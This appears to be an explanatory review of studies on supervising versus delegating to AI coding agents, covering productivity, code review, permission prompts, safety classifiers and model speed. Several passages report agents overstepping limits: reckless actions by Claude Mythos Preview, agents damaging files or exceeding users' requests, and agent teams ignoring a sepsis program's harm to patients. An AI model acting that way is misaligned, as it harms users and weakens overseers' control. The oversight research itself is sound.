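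| Change after agents arrived | No AI editor before | AI editor before |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already had AI editors gained almost no output on average from adding agents. They had 16–28% more commits in the first months, but by the sixth month they had an estimated 35% or so fewer than the researchers would have expected without agents. Code became more complex whether or not a project already had AI editors.

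The second group is small, though, and its standard error is wide enough that the true change in commits could be anywhere from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. Its projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 GitHub stars (similar to "likes") against 68, and busy projects may take longer to review and merge an agent's changes. Some developers in the first group may also have used AI editors that left no trace in the project's files.

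Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found a clearer gain from the agent in the Cursor code editor, which developers usually watch. According to LeadDev, an online publication for engineering managers, the study covered tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations and found that the agent greatly increased their output without worsening measures of quality, such as how often they had to undo changes. Demirer and colleagues put the gains in this study and in the student trial at 35–40%. More capable models don't necessarily make people talk to their agents less. Demirer and colleagues also cite a later analysis of Cursor, in which developers sent the agent 44% more messages per week after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, especially for complex tasks.

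*On Autopilot?* (2026) compares open-source pull requests from people alone, people working with AI, and AI alone. Those from people working with AI closed fastest, with some groups of them averaging less than a day. But most closed without any explicit review, so they may have closed quickly only because nobody looked at them closely.

### Agents that have to work with a user

Benchmarks usually test delegation. The agent gets a complete task description, works alone and receives a score for the final code. Several benchmarks from 2026 add a simulated user, so researchers can test the same model on the same task both by delegating it and by working interactively.

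In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions and gradually reveals the requirements, inspecting the agent's work and asking for corrections until it has conveyed the whole task. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as in the ordinary version, which has the same final test, even though they used many more tokens. They usually got the information they needed, but they introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements and broke working code as the feedback piled up.

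The comparison holds the model, the tasks and the test fixed, so it isolates the form of the interaction better than any of the studies of people. However, it does not show that supervision makes agents worse, because the agent that works alone has the full specification from the start, and few real users could write one. A fair comparison would give that agent the same incomplete instructions that start the long conversation, and it would presumably fail on every requirement they left out.

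*SWE-INTERACT* does show that working in a loop has its own drawback. Someone who knows exactly what they want should write it all down at the start, even if they plan to watch the agent work.

Besides sending messages, users change the code themselves while the agent works. *SWE-Touch* (2026) simulates this by making an edit partway through that conflicts with the task. The agent has to notice the edit and continue from the altered files. In the checkout example, the programmer might rewrite the discount rules by hand while the agent is correcting the tax calculation that depends on them. Earlier coding benchmarks left out such edits, so a high score on them is a poor guide to how well an agent works alongside a person.

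*SWE-Together* (2026), from researchers at Meta, reconstructs real coding sessions and has a simulated user step in when the agent needs correction. Stronger agents succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. This helps people working in a fast loop, who have less to correct, as well as people who delegate, who are more likely to come back to a good result.

### Why trials of AI against no AI don't settle it

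The best-known trial of AI coding tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), compared working with AI to working without it, and didn't compare a fast loop with delegating. The study, run by the AI evaluation group METR, had 16 developers do 246 tasks on mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the Cursor editor. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

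That result describes models from the first half of 2025. In August of that year METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

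METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but considers the new figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The study therefore lacked the tasks most likely to show a large benefit.

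Delegated tasks were also hard to time, because some developers worked on something else while the agent ran. Suppose someone spends five minutes briefing the agent, answers email for forty minutes and then reviews the result for ten. The task took 55 minutes if the email time counts and 15 if it doesn't. Reporting 55 hides the main benefit of delegation, which is that the developer can do other work in the meantime. The student trial left out the time the agent ran, which hid the time spent waiting by anyone who had nothing else to do. A fair comparison would count everything a person finishes in a day, including the other work.

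### Review becomes the limit

Counting everything developers finish over months avoids that problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use as many tokens as they liked, first in Cursor and then mostly in Claude Code.

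Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. But AI may not have caused all of it. He et al. compared each developer before and after adoption, relative to colleagues in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and better models, automatic reviewers or something unrelated to AI could explain it.

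The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or to roughly $19 per pull request. Since the developers themselves faced no price, the study gives some idea of what happens when tokens are effectively free. People wrote far more code, and their colleagues couldn't keep up with it. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company filled the gap with AI reviewers:

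| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the company lost nothing by reviewing less, because the reversal rate doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that works but is hard to change. The growing complexity that Agarwal and colleagues found in open-source projects is an example of this slower harm.

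AI-written code also took more of the reviewers' time. After adjusting for size and author, He and colleagues found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. These pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds.

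Review is limited outside that company too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviews that do happen. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

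That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it comes from a few people who submit many pull requests. The review rate for people who run many agents has fallen below 30%, lower than for people who delegate less. Agents don't account for the whole difference, because colleagues reviewed only about half of these people's work even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

Demirer and colleagues also tracked how much the extra code increased releases, the published versions of a program that users can install. Attended agents raised lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. Autocomplete raised lines written by 228% and releases by 10%. These results underlie the study's main finding, that all the tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%.

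The 180% total includes the effect of autonomous agents, but the 30% total adds up only the effects of autocomplete and attended agents. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers didn't estimate autonomous agents' effect on releases because these agents can't release software themselves. The study therefore can't show whether delegating leads to more finished software than working in a loop.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the code arriving at a stage grows by a factor of *A* and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

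[*θ* × *A*^−3 + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

Here *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when a stage receives 1% more code. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. After the first doubling, a cheaper or faster model adds little unless people also review more or need less time for each review. If the amount of code and the amount reviewers can handle both doubled, output would double.

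The formula is pessimistic in assuming that developers who write less code by hand don't spend the time they save on review. More capable models might also write code that needs less checking. But the limit applies to both ways of working, because the reviewer cares whether the author has already found the mistakes, not whether the author watched the agent work.

Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large online stores and found that most of the stores have had more of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not risen. Either the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

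### Which tasks suited which way of working

The value of delegation depends heavily on the task, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most recent figures on this. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. Their success improved quickly during 2026, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

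| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task affected agents' success more than its length did. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher who delegated that code would have to recognise the roughly three in four attempts that failed.

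Price probably isn't limiting the agents. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some used up to $23,000. The agents' success rates would probably be lower on a random sample of the researchers' work, since researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage.

Monitoring a training run and setting up a project's software both suit delegation because a person who stayed involved would add little. Monitoring takes hours of attention but very little judgement, and a program can report most of what goes wrong. Software setup, which gave the agent in the student trial much of its advantage, is tedious, and it is obvious whether it has succeeded.

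Longer research tasks often needed some human involvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Intervening once in a day's work is much less supervision than checking every step, but a researcher who never intervened would have lost many of those successes. Agents also rarely did high-level planning, which is consistent with how decisions were divided in Claude Code sessions.

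Tasks with unclear requirements also need a person, because only the person can supply the missing details. The results of *SWE-INTERACT* suggest settling as many requirements as possible before the agent starts, and answering its questions after that. A fast loop also helps someone who will have to maintain the code, as the students who preferred Copilot noticed. One said that Copilot's mistakes had helped them understand the changes.

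The benefit of AI depends on a project's age, though the evidence doesn't separate fast loops from delegation. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The increase in older projects was too small to distinguish from chance. Older projects probably contain more unwritten rules that an agent can't look up, which would make them poorly suited to unattended agents.

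None of these studies varied a model's speed while keeping the model, software and tasks the same, so they can't show how much more people would produce in a loop if answers came faster. A trial that did this would be fairly easy to run now that companies sell the same model at several speeds. Researchers could randomly assign developers to the standard or fast version, let them decide when to watch the model and when to leave it working, and count the work that passes review at the end of the week.

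## Is a closely supervised loop safer than a delegated run?

Close supervision might prevent harm that a review at the end of the week can't undo, such as a deleted database or a mistaken email, though such a review can still catch bad code. Short stretches of work should be easier to check, and the person can catch errors before later steps build on them. Someone who stays involved also keeps the skill and context needed to object.

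Supervision that prevents one kind of harm may do little about another. An agent can do serious damage with a single action, it can make small errors that add up, or its user can slowly lose the ability to judge its work.

### Short pieces of work can hide mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks. In each, a coding agent wrote a single function, which participants could read, edit, test and ask the agent about. In a third of the tasks, the function contained a mistake that the study's automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

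Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond running the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code.

In one task, the agent ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should be zero, but a seemingly just as thorough test with a cancelled charge would have missed it. When participants did produce evidence of a mistake, they overlooked what it meant in five of 35 cases.

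Skill seems to have helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely delegated. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others.

The experiment had no long delegated run for comparison, so it doesn't show whether short pieces are easier to check than long ones. But people who review finished runs also miss many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Half the answers were wrong, and the results imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers when they used the ordinary log of the agent's steps. A new display that listed the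 task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster, but they still accepted 11 of 24. Their average confidence in those wrong answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

In an earlier test by the same researchers, people could edit the agent's plan and take over its browser while it worked, but they had three tasks running at once. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, so being able to intervene was not enough to ensure a correct one.

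### Why people approve by habit

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervision tends to fail in factories and aircraft. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. They can probably click "approve" on a long series of harmless commands just as inattentively.

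Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the operator's job. A company automates a decision because the computer decides better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check the computer. If the two disagree, the operator has little reason to trust their own judgement.

Later researchers used the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to defer to an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. Repeated success also makes people monitor the system less. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in tasks immediately after a visible failure by the agent. When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that a single success can be enough for people to relax again.

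Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier for risky actions blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

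The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product, and didn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Still, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

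People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The results imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven actions, compared with about 54% for an automatic reviewer.

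The difference may come from the prompts. Yan's participants saw 18 requests about things like spending money and deleting files, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A programmer may see hundreds of technical commands before a dangerous one appears. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

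People approve more out of habit as the number of prompts grows, and the most closely supervised loop has the most prompts. This weakens the case that approving every step prevents the worst single actions.

### When the model outruns its reader

A person could skip the permission prompts and read the agent's output instead. Anthropic found that an average Claude Code turn contains 2,400 words (about 3,200 tokens), which would take ten minutes to read at an assumed 240 words a minute. A model writes that much in 53 seconds at 60 tokens per second, or in about four seconds at 750 tokens per second.

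If the agent makes a mistake a fifth of the way through the turn, the reader reaches it after two minutes, more than a minute after even the slower model has finished writing. Tool calls slow the agent down, but TraceLab's average turn lasted only 4.3 minutes with tools included. Someone who tries to read everything is therefore reviewing finished work, even if they never leave their desk.

This calculation holds the model and its text fixed, so only speed varies. Faster output doesn't make reading any harder if the agent waits for the person before continuing, but otherwise the agent gets further ahead of the person.

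People don't need to read every word, and much of the output may be code they can test. But code is slower to read than prose, and experts, who are best able to judge the work, have the most to read. The output from an expert's typical prompt takes more than 13 minutes to read, compared with two and a half minutes for a novice's.

Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a speed and by methods the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Fast models make decisions at a speed that is harder to follow, and capable models may also use methods that are harder to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview notes that more capable models often complete tasks in ways that are less intuitive to the average user.

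### Errors that build on each other

The case for checking during a run is stronger when one error spoils everything after it, because a person who catches that error early can fix it before other work depends on it.

Zhou and colleagues compared well-placed checks with a single check at the end. When the agent made its mistake early, the extra checks cut the total time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because participants only had to consider the most recent steps.

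These savings show the benefit of finding mistakes earlier, but not how many mistakes a final review would miss. The researchers' earlier observations of eight people hint that it could miss some. In three trials with a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first error. They had looked past it because they expected the agent to correct itself later. None of these experiments compared how many mistakes people caught when the same hidden ones were planted in a supervised run and a delegated run.

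*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who split large jobs into small tasks for agents, partly because the intermediate results were easier to understand and test. Because each task was small and quick, they often only glanced at the agent while it worked, or didn't watch it and reviewed the output instead. They still checked the work often, at the end of each task.

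Someone who approves every change can still miss a problem in how the changes work together. For example, one agent might change an online shop to apply discounts before tax, while another changes the receipts assuming that discounts are applied after tax. Both changes could pass their own tests, but customers would get receipts that don't match what they paid.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

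The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. These are the changes in the safety score when a team replaced the single agent:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
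| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

But more capable models don't always have a larger gap. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

The sepsis teams were less likely than the single agent to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for the single agent than for the team. Once the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents kept to their own part of the job and ignored or passed on problems they would have dealt with alone. The same behaviour appeared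 in the recommender task, but it explained less of the gap there.

Reviewing each coder's work before the team accepted it didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most effective approach was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

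The reviewers were AI agents, and people might notice more. But someone running several agents on one project and approving their work piece by piece could easily make the same omission. Frequent checks limit the damage from an early mistake, but someone still has to test the finished project. When one person's agents work on unrelated jobs, the main problem is divided attention, which this experiment didn't test.

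### Keeping the skill to object

The last part of the argument for close supervision is that it keeps the person familiar with the work. According to Bainbridge, operators who controlled a plant by hand would often arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in an emergency has no time for that. A programmer who opens an overnight agent's work in the morning has time, but has to reconstruct decisions they would already know about if they had followed the work.

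Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge worried that automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the job the same way. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one regular AI user said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code. If skill helps people find hidden mistakes, losing it would make every kind of review less reliable, including close supervision.

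Watching an agent probably doesn't preserve much skill, though. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Monitoring was part of the problem because it gave people responsibility without practice. A programmer who spends an afternoon approving an agent's commands writes no more code than one who leaves the agent alone. Code completion and chat leave more of the work to the programmer, so they should protect skill better than watching an agent does.

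The argument that programmers will lose skills rests mostly on an analogy with control rooms and cockpits. The loss would take years to measure and would be hard to separate from changes in the work itself. A more capable agent may also make some of the old skills unnecessary. But Bainbridge's warning applies most to very reliable systems, because their operators get the least practice at dealing with failure and so need the most training.

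### Approving plans and irreversible actions

A person could instead approve the plan and any action that can't be undone, then monitor the agent while it does the rest. People seem to take plans more seriously than commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a sound plan because they changed their mind after seeing it written out, but changing direction at that point still takes almost no effort.

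Plan approval has its own weaknesses. *Waypoint* cites another coding system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of plans, and points out that approval doesn't show how carefully they read them. It also cites interviews in which developers treated the plan as a stand-in for the work and reviewed the code less because they assumed the agent had followed the plan. Checking a plan makes sense only if something later confirms that the agent followed it.

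Irreversible actions are singled out because the harm they cause doesn't depend on how soon someone notices. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Staff had given the model more freedom than earlier ones and interacted with it less often. On rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

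For example, if a new model acts recklessly half as often per hour as its predecessor, but people let it run unattended for four times as many hours, they get twice as many incidents. If it also has access to more important systems, each incident can do more harm.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and changed its training in response. The model's capability, its freedom and the amount of human contact all changed together, so we can't tell how many of the incidents closer supervision would have prevented. Anthropic advised its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

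Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar principle. Its classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the harness returns to manual approval. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

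A check that misses one dangerous command in ten is good enough for a test copy of a shop but not for its customer records. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Fewer prompts should help them concentrate, but that may not be enough, since the paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

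Yan tested another way to reduce prompts. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-bounds actions that went ahead. For actions that should never happen, a "never" rule is safer than an "ask" rule.

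Some programmers vary their supervision with the stakes. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checks in when necessary. When he has Claude review a colleague's code, he goes back to interactive mode and reads each comment himself.

For the checkout bug, the programmer could approve a short plan that settles whether a gift voucher counts as a discount. The agent would then edit and test a copy of the shop, where mistakes are easy to undo, and the harness would stop it before the change reached real customers. The programmer would put a few complete orders through the copy instead of reading 2,400 words of output. The programmer would also have to write tax calculations by hand now and then to stay able to spot a wrong one.

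## Can faster models make interactive use competitive?

A programmer who wants to check an agent's work as it goes has to wait while the agent works. Since 2025, several companies have sold models fast enough to remove most of that waiting. The companies' experience gives some idea of the effect of speed alone, although most of the fast models also differed from slower ones in other ways.

### What Codex-Spark gave up for speed

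OpenAI released Codex-Spark in February 2026 for people who want to work alongside the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* compares it with the full-size GPT-5.3-Codex on two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tasks from real software projects, Spark reached similar accuracy in two to three minutes, while the larger model needed 15 to 17. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Spark scored 58.4% and the larger model 77.3%.

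Whether that is a good trade depends on what the programmer does during the wait. Suppose the times from SWE-Bench Pro also applied to the Terminal-Bench tasks, and the programmer spent three minutes reviewing each attempt, caught every failure and tried again:

| | Codex-Spark | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 2.5 min | 16 min |
| Success rate | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Programmer's time per success, if they wait | 9.4 min | 24.6 min |
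| Programmer's time per success, if they do other work | 5.1 min | 3.9 min |

Spark is the better choice for a programmer who waits while the model works, and the larger model is better for one who has other work to do. Spark doesn't run tests unless the user asks, so its work may take longer to review. Even if each review took six minutes, a programmer who waits would spend only 14.6 minutes per success.

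OpenAI estimated these times by adding up the time for reading the prompt, writing the output, running tools and using the network. Spark is also a smaller model, so the comparison reflects differences in capability as well as speed.

### Cognition's turn towards longer runs

Cognition's SWE-1.5 ran at up to 950 tokens per second in October 2025. That month, Pan and colleagues complained that companies had a marketing incentive to make agents slower, because long autonomous runs attracted headlines. They expected the focus to return to speed.

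Cognition's SWE-1.6, previewed in March 2026, also ran at 950 tokens per second. A commenter in Hacker News' *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence* quotes 1,000 tokens per second for its successor, SWE-1.7, on Cerebras chips. But LLM Reference's *SWE-2* (2026) describes the model Cognition launched in September as one for long asynchronous tasks, the opposite of interactive use.

Fast models can still be popular. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reports that SWE-1.6 became the most used model in Windsurf, the company's code editor. Customers liked both its speed and its cost, so its popularity doesn't show which mattered more. In the same post, Cognition announces a shift to "self-driving software development". The company had always worked on both speed and autonomy, and its customers may want both.

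### Full-size models at high speed

Buyers no longer have to choose a small model to get this kind of speed. In May 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second, nearly seven times as fast as the next-fastest provider. OpenAI followed in August with GPT‑5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists Ultrafast versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

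These versions make it possible to test speed with capability held fixed. Cerebras ran GPT‑5.6 Sol in the same harness at standard and Ultrafast speed on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. The fast version finished 5.6 times as quickly, with no loss of quality. This is the chip supplier's own test, but the result is plausible. By Amdahl's law, generating output 14 times as fast would make the whole task 5.6 times as fast if generation took about 88% of the original time. In TraceLab's average turn, the model took only 41% of the time, so the same speedup would make the turn 1.6 times as fast.

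OpenAI expects Ultrafast to turn research that used to run overnight into "an interactive working session". Its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. OpenAI reports that Ultrafast lets them go through several rounds in a day.

That may be a large gain, but it doesn't necessarily make the work interactive. A ten-hour job that runs 5.6 times as fast still takes an hour and 47 minutes. A researcher could fit four such jobs into a working day, but would leave the desk during each one. And if the experiments consist mostly of training other models, generating text faster would save much less time.

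OpenAI's engineers also use Ultrafast during outages, which is a better example of speed favouring interaction. The model reads logs and suggests what to check next while the evidence is still changing, but the engineers still decide what to deploy. Instructions written at the start would soon be out of date, and every minute of delay prolongs the outage.

Faster models can also keep people's attention on a task during ordinary work. Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, told Cerebras that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can switch to something else. His account fits Cognition's idea of a "semi-async valley of death", though he works for the company that sells the model.

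### Do people pay for speed?

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, spent 80% of its AI budget in April 2026 on the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers refused to switch. SemiAnalysis had never before given up the best available model for faster output.

At the time, fast output cost six times the standard price, so 80% of spending was a much smaller share of use. If the other 20% went on standard output from the same model, 40% of the tokens were fast.

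The premium can be worth paying even at that price if a programmer is waiting for the answer. SemiAnalysis measured standard output at about 40 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens took just over four minutes. Fast mode no longer quite doubled the speed, but it would have saved nearly two minutes. At $90 an hour, that is almost $3 of the programmer's time, for an extra $1.25 in output charges. If the programmer is busy with other work, the $1.25 might buy nothing of value.

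Engineers at one firm that writes about computer chips are not typical customers. Around the same time, SemiAnalysis judged that Opus 4.6's fast mode was the only paid speed option that had gained significant adoption. Spending also doesn't show how people supervised the model, since an engineer could pay for fast output and approve it all without reading it.

### Why hands-on users found Mythos slow

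Some evidence favours autonomous agents. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the benefits were less clear when people worked with the model hands-on. Some users found it too slow, and long autonomous runs better brought out its coding ability. Thinking Machines, an AI company that builds models for live conversation, quotes this passage in its announcement *Interaction Models* as a sign that AI companies have neglected interactive use.

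Slow output could explain the remark, but so could the model's training or the software around it. Users who complain that a model is slow mean that it takes too long to finish, which depends on output speed, how much the model writes, and how long tools and approvals take.

Some evidence suggests that output speed matters by itself. Cognition let programmers compare two models on real tasks without knowing which was which. SWE-1.5 did better than the company expected, and *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to its speed. The programmers could still see which model answered first, so they could have favoured it for its speed.

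The same post has better evidence on training. SWE-1.6 starts from the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5 and writes at the same speed, but Cognition gave it far more reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but it also began to overthink, check its work excessively and take more steps. It sometimes ran commands one after another when it could have run them at the same time.

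A model can become slower to work with even though its output speed hasn't changed. If extra training makes it write three times as many tokens for a simple request, the user waits as long at 950 tokens per second as they would have at 317 before the training. The extra tokens are a nuisance to someone who wants one line changed, but they may be worthwhile in a long run with nobody waiting, because an agent that checks its work twice may catch an error that would spoil the next five hours.

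Interactive use also depends on the interface. SWE-1.6 learned to search with terminal commands instead of the search tools Cognition had given it, because commands can do more. But complex commands are harder to follow, and users had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. That is 180 to 360 approval requests an hour, enough to make approval a habit. Baronio and colleagues observe that without these requests, users might have switched to another task.

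Anthropic's remark doesn't show which explanation is right for Mythos. One test would be to give hands-on users the same model at two speeds. If they still gained less at the faster speed than people who ran it autonomously, the cause would be training or the interface. Faster chips are unlikely to solve the whole problem, given the experience with SWE-1.6.

AI companies can also train models to ask more questions. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. Some customers dislike this, so the guide includes instructions that make the model continue without asking.

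### Models that listen while they talk

Thinking Machines sees the interface as the main obstacle. A person and an ordinary model take turns, and the model receives no new input while it writes its answer. The company compares this to settling an important disagreement by email. In May 2026 it previewed a model that can speak while continuously taking in sound, video and text.

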